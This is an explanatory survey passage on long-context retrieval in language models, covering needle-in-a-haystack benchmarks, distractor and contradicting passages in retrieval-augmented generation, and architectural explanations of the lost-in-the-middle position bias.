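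Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) built *NoLiMa* to remove the exact match between question and needle. In one example, the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki and make that connection while searching. Harder questions need a further step, such as knowing which region a city is in. The benchmark has 58 question-needle pairs, with each needle placed at 26 evenly spaced depths in each of five haystacks made from book excerpts. This gives 7,540 trials per context length for each model.

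The study tested 12 models that accept at least 128,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of them, and its first column covers contexts of up to about 1,000 tokens.

| Model | Short | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.3 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 55.5 | 48.2 |
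| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 |

At 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the smallest advertised context window, ten of the 12 models scored less than half their short-context scores. When Modarressi and colleagues changed the questions to repeat the needle's words, accuracy hardly fell with length. Shared words therefore explain much of the near-perfect performance on older needle tests.

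They also separated length from position by placing needles at the same distances from the end of contexts of different lengths, always within the last 2,000 tokens. On questions that needed two steps, accuracy still dropped as the context grew. Since the distance between needle and question stayed the same, the extra text before the needle must have caused the drop, which fits the account of attention spreading over more tokens.

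Chroma objects that 72.4% of the pairs require outside knowledge, so *NoLiMa* tests knowledge and search together. This matters when comparing models, since one may not know where the Kiasma museum is, but it matters less for the effect of length. GPT-4o answered nearly every question correctly in short contexts, so it had the knowledge, and lengthening the context did not change what it knew. Using that knowledge may be harder while searching, but that would still be an effect of length.

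*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) partly addresses this objection by adapting the benchmark. Its haystacks run from 10,000 to a million characters, and the model must cite the needle as well as answer. Some versions add a second needle that either agrees with world knowledge or contradicts it, which makes it possible to detect when a model answers from memory instead of the text.

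Small recent models still do badly on *NoLiMa*. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score dropped from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more ordinary question-answering task over the same range, Qwen2.5-7B dropped only from 86.4% to 77.0%, and Qwen3-4B from 85.2% to 75.4%. The effect of length therefore depends heavily on how hard the relevant text is to recognise. Length may reduce performance even when the model finds all the evidence, as *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports.

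### Choosing among near-identical items

A test can also be hard because many parts of the text match the question equally well. One example is multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), which Google DeepMind developed and OpenAI turned into a public dataset. The context is a long conversation in which the user repeatedly asks for short pieces of writing, and several requests are identical. In the eight-needle version, the user might ask for a poem about tapirs eight times and get eight different poems. At the end, the model must reproduce, say, the third one. All eight poems match the request, so the model must also keep track of their order.

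The score measures how closely the output matches the requested text, so a model that returns the wrong poem still gets some credit for any words the two poems share. A score of 80% therefore does not mean that the model chose the right item in 80% of cases.

In early 2026, the leading models could all take in more text than they could reliably search, and their scores on this test differed widely. At 256,000 tokens, according to the news site Aigazine, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 92 to 93% on the second version of MRCR, GPT-5.2 63.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 45.4%. At a million tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 76 to 78% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, scored 36% at that length, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*.

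By the autumn, the best score was close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with 512,000 to a million, according to a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison. The strongest models now have little trouble picking one item from several similar ones, even in a context of several hundred thousand tokens. But the question in this test shares words with the items, so a near-perfect score doesn't show that the same model would find a needle like the one about the Kiasma museum at that length.

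Tasks that require several steps of search still show a loss. In GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, the context is a long list of links between nodes with random names. In one version, the model lists the parents of a given node, meaning the nodes that link to it. In the other, it performs a breadth-first search, which means following links outward from the starting node and listing the nodes it reaches after a set number of steps. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of the listed nodes that are correct with the share of the correct nodes that the model listed. Anthropic published these in June 2026, in its report on Claude Mythos 5:

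| Model | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M | Search, 256K | Search, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

When the context grew from 256,000 to a million tokens, Mythos 5's score fell by only 2.5 points on finding the parents of one node, but by 11.7 points on following a chain of links. GPT-5.5's score fell by about 30 points on both tasks, so at a million tokens it already had trouble finding single links.

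The comparison between companies is not exact. Anthropic took GPT-5.5's figures from OpenAI's announcement, but it tested its own models with a clearer prompt for the search and scored them with a corrected metric, which gives full marks to an empty answer when no node qualifies. Some of the difference may come from these changes. The decline with length is also an imperfect measure of the effect of length, because a longer context contains a larger graph. Chroma raised this objection to GraphWalks in 2025. Unlike the irrelevant text added in a needle test, the text added in GraphWalks can change what the model has to work out.

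Since then, Anthropic has moved further from tests that isolate length. The long-context section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports only ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5, in sessions that used up to a million tokens. Such sessions are closer to how people use long contexts than searching for one sentence. But sessions run longer when the program is large or the work goes badly, so the score doesn't separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the task.

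## The effect of distracting passages

Tests of length vary how much text surrounds the answer, but the content of that text also matters, because some passages mislead a model far more than others. Suppose a system must name the winner of the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and the gold passage gives Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. The table shows an invented example of each kind of distractor that could appear alongside the gold passage.

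| Kind of distractor | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text | "An octopus has three hearts, and two of them pump blood to the gills." |
| Same topic without the answer (hard negative) | "The physics prize is one of five that Alfred Nobel set out in his will." |
| Text that suggests a wrong answer | "Visitors to the museum often guess that Marie Curie won the first physics prize." |
| Text that contradicts the gold passage | "Hendrik Lorentz won the first Nobel Prize in Physics in 1901." |

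A model can set aside the passages about the octopus, the will and the museum visitors by reading carefully. The Lorentz passage is false, but its wording doesn't show this. To reject it, a model must notice that it contradicts another passage and have some reason to prefer the other.

### One irrelevant sentence

An influential early experiment used arithmetic problems instead of retrieved passages. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added a sentence irrelevant to the solution to each of 100 school-level word problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is Jessica's age. The added sentence compares the age of Claire's father twenty years ago with Jessica's.

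When it wrote out its steps, Codex, an OpenAI model, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 problems with an added sentence. It solved 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. Sentences about a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem lowered accuracy more than sentences with new names.

The drop from 95.0% probably overstates the harm. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and a problem solved by luck can be missed after any change in wording. This selection affects the results for on-topic and off-topic sentences alike, so the 17.6-point gap between them is more reliable.

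The model solved only 6% of the 100 problems correctly whichever sentence was added. This is a harsh standard because the sample had about 40 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 97% chance of solving each version would get all 40 right only 30% of the time.

Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the majority answer of 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. Models released after 2023 were also distracted. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems with precisely controlled distractors and found that these still disrupted both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic. Training on strong distractors helped, even on problems unlike those used in training.

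In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) tested Llama-2-13B on 500 questions from each of five datasets, with no passage, the top Google result, a low-ranked result or a random passage. Random passages lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on average. On two datasets, accuracy was lower even with the top result than with no passage. One of these contains estimation questions, such as how many high fives LeBron James has given, which search results seldom help answer.

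None of these tests guaranteed a gold passage, so they show how much a useless passage can mislead a model that already had the answer. Without retrieval, Llama-2-13B correctly named the actor who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. Given a passage about an actor named Jason who played a different character, it answered incorrectly.

Yoran and colleagues then read through Natural Questions cases that the model got right without retrieval and wrong with it. The wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked search result, and 37% of the time when it was random. Models often copy from text that resembles an answer. Random passages usually cause errors in some other way, since most of the wrong answers did not appear in them.

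A small amount of training removed most of this weakness. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, pairing each with a top result, a low-ranked result or a random passage with equal probability. When given random passages, the trained model did about as well as a model they had trained and tested without any passages.

### Whether random passages can help

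A few months later, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Power of Noise* that random passages could raise accuracy. They tested Llama-2-7B and three other small models on Natural Questions. They put the gold passage directly before the question and filled the space in front of it with either the retriever's top results that lacked the answer or random Wikipedia passages. The table shows Llama-2-7B's accuracy in percent. Its two columns compare contexts of about the same length, since all passages were up to 100 words long.

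| Passages added | Top results without the answer | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

With 14 added passages, the distractor effect was 17.4 points. Surprisingly, adding 14 random passages to the gold passage gave a better score than the gold passage alone. The gain was only 2.2 points for Llama-2-7B, but MPT-7B rose from 21.5% to as high as 29.3%.

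The study became known for an improvement of up to 35% from adding random passages. This is a relative figure from a more realistic test, in which a gold passage was not guaranteed. Llama-2-7B scored 18.7% with four retrieved passages and 25.3% when 15 random passages were added, a gain of 6.6 points. The effect also depended on position, and when the gold passage was farthest from the question, 14 random passages lowered the model's accuracy from 56.4% to 35.3%. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that random text may help because attention sometimes concentrates on too few tokens and random text spreads it out again.

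This result has not held up in general. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with the original settings and then changed them one at a time. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or the code "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer, and the program cut off every output after 15 tokens. The original setup also left out the chat format that Llama-2's chat version expects.

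With the same settings, three newer models (Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5) did best with the gold passage alone. Adding 12 random passages raised Llama-3-8B's score from 14.6% to 68.7%, but this changed the format of its output more than its ability to find the answer. With only the gold passage, 73.6% of its outputs contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, instead of an answer.

Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, allowed answers of up to 100 tokens, and removed the length limit and the "NO-RES" option from the instruction. All five models became more accurate, and adding 14 random passages improved none of them. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.9% and Qwen2.5's from 87.1% to 86.8%. The earlier gain had come mostly from a prompt that lowered accuracy when the models received only the gold passage.

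With a differently worded instruction, Qwen2.5 still gained 2.2 points from 14 random passages, though the other four models lost accuracy. The revised prompts were tested only on contexts with the gold passage next to the question. Neither study tested a better prompt on the more realistic mix of retrieved and random passages.

Text on the same topic can also help without containing the answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B had to complete the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its top guesses included "love" and "football", but shifted to "Spanish" when the prompt began with a sentence about Russian being the main language in Russia. The added sentence clarified what kind of answer was needed. Irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the score of the correct word in nearly all the models in that study.

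### Scoring how distracting a passage is

The experiments so far sort passages into a few classes. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave each passage a score instead. They show the model a question q and one passage p that does not answer it, with the instruction to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does anything else:

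$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

If the model would abstain with a probability of 0.3, the passage scores 0.7. The score takes little compute because it needs only the probability of one reply and no generated text. However, a model that ignores the passage and answers correctly from memory also counts as distracted. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, because the model's memory is the same for all of them.

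They collected distracting passages in three ways. The simplest was to run an ordinary retriever, with or without a second model to re-rank its results, and take the highest result that did not contain or imply the answer. They also altered the search itself by subtracting the answer's vector from the question's vector,

$$E(q,a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda\,E_D(a)$$

where $E_Q$ and $E_D$ turn a question and a passage into vectors and λ sets how strongly the search avoids the answer. This looks for text that is close to the question but far from its answer. Finally, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of passage: on a related topic, about a hypothetical situation with a different answer, denying a wrong answer ("it is a common misconception that..."), and proposing a wrong answer with a hedge such as "may have been".

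The retriever with re-ranking produced the most distracting passages overall, which agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that better retrievers pick more harmful distractors. But for about 48% of questions, one of the other methods produced a more distracting passage. Among the written passages, those that only shared the question's topic distracted models least, and hedged wrong answers distracted them most. Resemblance to the question therefore explains only part of the harm, and a passage is more harmful when it also contains something the model can give as an answer.

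To check that the score predicts errors when the answer is available, Amiraz and colleagues paired the gold passage with one distractor, in both orders, on Natural Questions. They called a distractor hard if it scored above 0.8 and weak if it scored below 0.2. The table gives each model's accuracy with the gold passage alone, in percent, and the points it lost with each kind of distractor:

| Model | Accuracy with gold only | Loss with a weak distractor | Loss with a hard distractor |
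|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A single hard distractor lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points across the seven models tested. Size helped only a little. The Llama model with 3 billion parameters lost 11.1 points, and the one with 70 billion lost 5.9.

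Scores from different models were highly correlated, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the distracting effect is largely a property of the passage itself. A strong correlation means that models tend to rank passages in a similar order, but one of their examples suggests that a passage that misleads a small model can still be nearly harmless to a larger one. In that example, the question asks which film features the song "On the Road Again" (*Honeysuckle Rose*), and the distractor describes it as a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The passage scored 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

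They then used these passages to build three training sets from 800 questions, with five passages per question: the retriever's top five, the re-ranked top five, and a "hard" set. Half of the hard examples contained one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones, and the other half contained only distracting ones. On WebQuestions, which was not used in training, Llama-3.2-3B scored 49.7% after training on the hard set, at most 42.1% after training on either of the others, and 41.9% without this training. Llama-3.1-8B did best with the hard set on three of four datasets, by smaller margins, and slightly worse with it on the fourth.

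Most of the improvement came from questions whose passages did not contain the answer. On such questions in TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B scored 54.1% after training on the hard set and 36.9% on the ordinary one. When a relevant passage was present, the larger model often scored slightly lower, for example 59.8% against 63.2% for the re-ranked set on Natural Questions. The training seems to have taught the models to answer from memory when no passage helps, more than to make better use of a relevant one.

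In *PRISMRAG*, Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues at Meta (2025) made distractors by changing names, places or dates in the gold passage, and reworded the question so that both versions of the passage offered a plausible answer. Llama-3.1-70B's average score on 12 benchmarks rose from 78.4% to 83.8% after training. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share with false or misleading information. Only a quarter of the training examples targeted distractors, and the rest taught the model to plan its reasoning, so the gain doesn't show the effect of distractor training alone.

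### Similarity at equal length

None of these experiments uses long documents, where adding a look-alike also adds thousands of tokens. The MUDDLE benchmark, on which gpt-5-mini showed a length effect of 1.5 points and a distractor effect of 4.1, separates the two effects by matching lengths. For each of its 270 questions, Luo and colleagues searched for documents on the same topic as the source. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 try to answer the question from each candidate's title and abstract, discarded any candidate that gave the answer away, and reviewed the rest by hand to select the hard negatives. The random documents for each question were hard negatives from other questions, so both kinds were real documents of 10 to 40 pages from the same pool.

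The full results, in percent, are much less uniform than those for gpt-5-mini alone:

| Documents added to the source | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Two random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Two hard negatives | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Four random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Four hard negatives | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

gpt-5-mini scored lower with hard negatives than with random documents at both sizes. If the two kinds of document were equally harmful, a pooled difference at least this large would appear about 1.6% of the time (p = 0.016). Luo and colleagues based their main claim on gpt-5-mini because its scores varied most across the conditions, a choice that makes an effect easier to find. Adjusting for three models would triple the p-value to 0.048, which is borderline.

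Gemini-3.5-flash scored 1.5 points higher with four hard negatives than with four random documents. That is a difference of four questions out of 270, which is too small to count as a measurable effect. Grok-4.3 did worse with hard negatives than with random documents only when it was given four documents. Topically similar documents seem to lower some recent models' scores by a few points at this scale and to have no effect on others that 270 questions can detect. Llama-2-7B's 17.4-point drop in 2024 does not predict how current models perform, though that test also used different questions and different, short passages.

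### Passages that contradict the answer

Luo and colleagues checked that their hard negatives did not contain the right answer, but not whether they gave a wrong one. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) deliberately created such documents. For a question about the tallest building in the world, a "conflicting" passage would name Taipei 101 instead of the Burj Khalifa, and a "negated" passage would keep the right name but deny the claim. An "adversarial" passage makes a similar statement about a different subject. For example, a statement about where Iowa State's football coach comes from becomes one about the home town of a player from another university. This passage is a very close hard negative because it doesn't contradict anything.

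Won and colleagues started from sets of retrieved passages that contained the answer and changed one passage in each. These are the accuracies, in percent, of a language model without special training on the three largest of their five datasets:

| Dataset | Questions | Unchanged | Conflicting | Negated | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-wiki | 327 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 54.7 | 30.0 |
| WebQ | 264 | 24.2 | 20.5 | 46.2 | 22.4 |
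| MedQA | 57 | 35.1 | 22.8 | 49.1 | 24.6 |

Conflicting passages lowered accuracy on every dataset, and lowered it more than adversarial passages did on these three. Accuracy was already low with unchanged passages, so it had less room to fall. The other two datasets had 25 and 30 questions, so one question changes accuracy by three or four points.

Negated passages raised accuracy by 14 to 24 points. Won and colleagues attribute this to the model matching words instead of following the logic, since a passage that denies the right answer still mentions it. The misconception passages that Amiraz and colleagues generated fit the same explanation. They mention a wrong answer in order to deny it, and models often gave that wrong answer. When the denied answer is correct, an accuracy score can't show that the model ignored the negation.

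False passages do more harm when the context has no accurate passage left to contradict them. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) edited one, two or all three of the passages found by a small retrieval system to make them false, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid. The generator was a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B. Of the runs it had answered correctly with clean passages, it failed 35.7% with one edited passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. When the edits changed a name or number, it repeated the false value in about 15% of runs. More often it declined to answer, as it did in 62.9% of runs when all three passages were false. However, 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false value also said that the information was insufficient, so declining didn't always mean that the model had rejected the false text.

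### When a model declines to answer

Fasolino also gave the same model true passages on unrelated subjects. The questions were about well-known facts, and the model answered 83.7% of them correctly without any passages and 77.6% with the clean retrieved passages. With the unrelated passages, it declined to answer all 147 questions. The prompt required it to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to reply "Not enough information" when the context fell short.

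The fall from 83.7% to zero caused by harmless text is better explained by the model following its prompt than by distraction, though by the usual measure it is the worst distractor effect possible. A distracted model would copy from the passages on some questions, as Llama-2-13B did for Yoran and colleagues, and ignore them on others. This model responded the same way all 147 times, as the prompt instructed. Its losses with clean passages also seem to come from following the prompt. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered correctly from memory but declined when the retriever failed to find the fact.

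The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because the run without passages also used a different instruction, which told the model to answer from its own knowledge. A decisive test would keep the unrelated passages and let the model use its memory. If accuracy returned to about 84%, the whole fall came from the model following its instruction, and any remaining shortfall would be distraction. Yoran and colleagues' tests come closest to this because they rewarded answers from memory, and random passages still lowered Llama-2-13B's score by more than 10 points. Both effects are probably real, and which one is larger probably depends on the prompt. Fasolino's result also rests on one small model and only 37 distinct questions.

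Refusing to answer is an error when the answer is in the context. Mazuryk and colleagues tested Llama-2 with the gold passage as the only document, using the chat format and the original instruction, and found the refusal response "NO-RES" in 51.7% of its wrong outputs. Giving a model the option to refuse can make it refuse too often, even without distracting passages.

Luo and colleagues' prompt restricts the model to the documents and counts refusals as wrong, so some of gpt-5-mini's 4.1-point loss may come from extra refusals rather than wrong answers. Amiraz and colleagues treat abstaining as the ideal response when they score a passage, but in their training results a model scores better if it recalls the answer when no passage contains it. That is an improvement for a general assistant, but a hospital that wants every answer to come from a patient's records would have reason to avoid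 the same training.

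## Why position affects attention

Distracting passages do harm through their content, but the position effect must have another cause, because moving the gold passage doesn't change the wording of any passage. Researchers have looked for that cause in the transformer's design and in the demands of its training. Most of their explanations cover only one end of the U-shaped curve, and most rest on measurements of attention or influence rather than correct answers.

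### The causal mask

The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so early tokens can influence more positions than late ones. Stacking layers compounds the difference, because from the second layer on, a token attends to vectors that already contain information from earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalized this as a theorem in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*.

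Three tokens are enough to see how it works. Suppose each one spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it. The table gives the share of each input token in the third token's vector:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

In the second layer, the third token's vector is the average of the three first-layer vectors. The first of these is all token 1, the second is half token 1, and the third is one-third token 1, so token 1's share of the average is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9 ≈ 0.61.

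In general, if $A^{(t)}$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer t, token j's share in token i's vector is entry (i, j) of the product $A^{(t)} \cdots A^{(0)}$. Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, and that the share of any later token j is at most

$$C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\big)^{t}$$

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The result holds for any text, provided the network's weights stay within fixed bounds. It depends on the softmax, which never gives an available token a weight of exactly zero, so every route back to the first token stays open.

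They also trained small networks that had only attention layers. Each network received eight labelled items and had to give the label of the one that matched a query. In training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions. Adding layers still biased the networks towards early items, whichever position encoding they used.

The trouble is that real models don't behave as the theorem predicts. A deep model would draw on almost nothing but its first token, and GPT-3.5-Turbo would have had no recency bias. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the mismatch to a part of the transformer that the theorem leaves out. A transformer layer doesn't replace a token's vector. It adds the output of attention to the existing vector, through what engineers call a residual connection. If $\lambda_t$ is the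 relative strength of attention in layer t, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves each vector as it was, then each layer multiplies by

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

With λ = 1/2 in the three-token example, the shares after three layers are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30 instead of 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. The middle token now has the smallest share, so the shares form a U-shape. After ten layers the U-shape is gone, and the shares are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that in an infinitely deep network, later tokens keep a share only if the sum of the λ values is finite.

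Real networks have a limited number of layers, so researchers measured λ in ten models with public weights and predicted how much each input token should influence the next word. They compared these predictions with how much small changes to each token's vector affected the model's output. They measured error as the average distance that influence would have to move for the two profiles to match, as a share of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the error was 0.62 without residual connections and 0.09 with them. The measured profiles were broad and often U-shaped.

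The U-shape appears before training, according to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026). In a network with random weights, queries and keys are unrelated, so attention is nearly even, as in the three-token example. Chowdhury filled a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights and measured how much each of 2,048 input positions influenced the last one. Influence was high at the start, stayed low through the middle, and spiked at the final token. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, and the trained version of the model had the same overall shape.

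Both studies acknowledge that these results about influence do not fully explain accuracy. The residual connection favours the last token and the mask favours the first, but in Liu and colleagues' prompt these tokens belong to the question and the instruction, not to a passage. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) also shows that neither masking nor residual connections force a U-shape by themselves.

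Herasimchyk and colleagues found a U-shaped influence profile in the base version of Qwen3-8B, but Li and colleagues found that the model's accuracy in English varied by only 3.5 points in their 20-passage test. The two tests differ in context length, and the second used easy distractors. Even so, an architectural bias toward certain positions evidently doesn't have to produce a large position gap.

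### Attention sinks

Softmax weights sum to one, so an attention head must distribute its full weight even when no earlier token matches the query. In trained models, much of this spare weight goes to the first few tokens, whatever they are. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) calls these tokens attention sinks.

To test the idea, they trained two 160-million-parameter models identically, except that every training text for one included a dedicated sink token. Both learned about equally well. The model with the extra token concentrated its attention on it across layers and heads and paid less attention to the other initial tokens. When processing a continuous stream of text, it needed to keep only that one initial token to stay stable, while the ordinary model needed several.

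The attention weight on a sink can be large. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) measures how attention in small models falls over distances of 5 to 95 tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, a token 95 places back got 13% as much attention as one five places back. At exactly 100 places the figure was 367%, because for some of the sampled positions the token 100 places back was the sink at the start of the text.

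The causal mask helps explain why the attention sink sits at the start, since the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. Wu and colleagues cite experiments by Gu and others in which each token could attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens. The sink still formed on the first token of the whole text, not on the first token of each window. When the mask instead let all tokens attend to an entire opening block, sinks formed throughout that block.

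Sinks can explain why little weight is left for the passages, but on their own they don't explain why the first passage gets more of it than the middle ones. When a sink absorbs weight, the softmax reduces the weight of every other token by the same factor. In a retrieval prompt, the opening tokens come from the instruction, so the first passage loses the same proportion of its weight as the tenth.

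### Decay with distance

Position encoding may explain the other end of the curve. If attention scores fall with distance, passages near the question have an advantage. Su and colleagues presented this decay as a benefit of RoPE, and their claim holds under a particular condition.

Each pair of numbers in a query and key contributes $|q||k|\cos(\varphi + (m-n)\theta)$ to the score. For a slowly rotating pair, with θ at 0.0001 radians per token, the cosine is 0.995 at a distance of 1,000 tokens and 0.54 at 10,000 if the query and key point the same way before the rotation (φ = 0). But if φ is −0.5, the cosine rises from 0.88 at distance zero to 1 at 5,000 tokens, then falls back to 0.88 at 10,000. The pair then adds more to a token's score when the token is 5,000 places away than when it is adjacent.

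Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Round and Round We Go!* that for any query and any distance, some key exists for which RoPE gives the highest weight at that distance. When queries and keys are random and independent, the expected score is zero at every distance. The score decays with distance when both are the same constant vector, the case Su and colleagues analysed, which is uncommon in practice.

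In Gemma 7B, a Google model, the slow pairs were much larger than the fast ones and so could affect the scores most. A few heads, mainly in the first and last layers, used the fast pairs to attend to an exact position, such as the previous token. If the query and key start out aligned, the slowest pair loses only about 4% of its contribution over the 2,950 tokens of a 20-passage context, while the contribution of a pair that turns ten times as fast would go from +1 to −0.98. How much distance affects a head's scores therefore depends on which pairs it uses.

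The effect of stacking layers also complicates the story. Wu and colleagues analysed ALiBi, an encoding that subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. Within one layer, the weight of a token x places back falls roughly as $e^{-mx}$, where m is the size of the penalty. Across t layers, however, the number of routes by which information can travel x places grows with x, and the total influence is highest at

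$$x^{*} = \frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

With m = 0.1 and 32 layers, influence peaks about 304 tokens back, and doubling the number of layers doubles that distance. Influence falls off on both sides, so the mask and distance decay together don't produce the U-shaped curve that Liu and colleagues found, at least not in a network without residual connections.

Liu and colleagues' experiment also shows that RoPE isn't necessary for a U-shaped accuracy curve. Both the base and instruction-tuned versions of MPT-30B had one, and the model uses ALiBi instead. Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted MPT-30B's influence profile to within 0.02 using only its mask, fixed distance penalties and measured λ values, with no information about the text's content. That was their closest match among the ten models.

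ALiBi also penalises distance, and more steeply than RoPE's slow pairs do, so the MPT-30B result isn't evidence against distance decay in general. Better evidence comes from models with no position encoding. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found that such models perform nearly as well as standard ones and still learn to represent each token's position. They suspect that the model can infer this position from how many predecessors the causal mask lets the token attend to.

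The larger limitation is that decay can favour only the end of the context. That bias fits the long-context tests by Yen and colleagues, in which most models did best when the gold passage was near the question, but it can't explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo did best when that passage came first.

### What training rewards

A network's architecture only makes some behaviour easier to learn. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, argue that the U-shaped curve is a sensible response to the demands of training. They trained the GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B architectures from scratch on two tests from research on human memory.

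Every list had 64 randomly chosen nouns. In the free recall task, the network had to produce the whole list in any order, so all positions mattered equally. In the running span task, it had to produce only the last n items, with n chosen at random from 1 to 7, so it had to produce the final item in every trial and the seventh from the end in about one in seven. A third group of networks had to do both tasks for each list. All the networks trained on 100,000 lists.

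On free recall alone, the networks remembered nearly everything and favoured the start of the list only in the order of their output, usually beginning with the first item and continuing in sequence. On running span alone, they recalled later items better. With both tasks, the accuracy of the GPT-2 networks moved towards a U-shape. The Llama network stayed almost perfect, but it began its recall sometimes from the beginning of the list and sometimes from the end.

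People who memorise lists also tend to start at the beginning and recall neighbouring items together. Salvatore and colleagues cite an analysis of human memory in which this is the best strategy when the whole list matters. They also cite the long-standing view that people favour recent items because recent things are more likely to come up again. The comparison is suggestive, but the similarity is mainly in the order of recall, since a person would forget most of a 64-word list and these networks forgot almost none of it on free recall.

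Results from two control networks help connect the training account with the causal mask. A recurrent network, which processes a list one item at a time, also started recall from the beginning and recalled early items best. T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, recalled items about equally well at every position and began recall anywhere in the list. Liu and colleagues likewise found almost no position gap in an encoder-decoder model within its training length.

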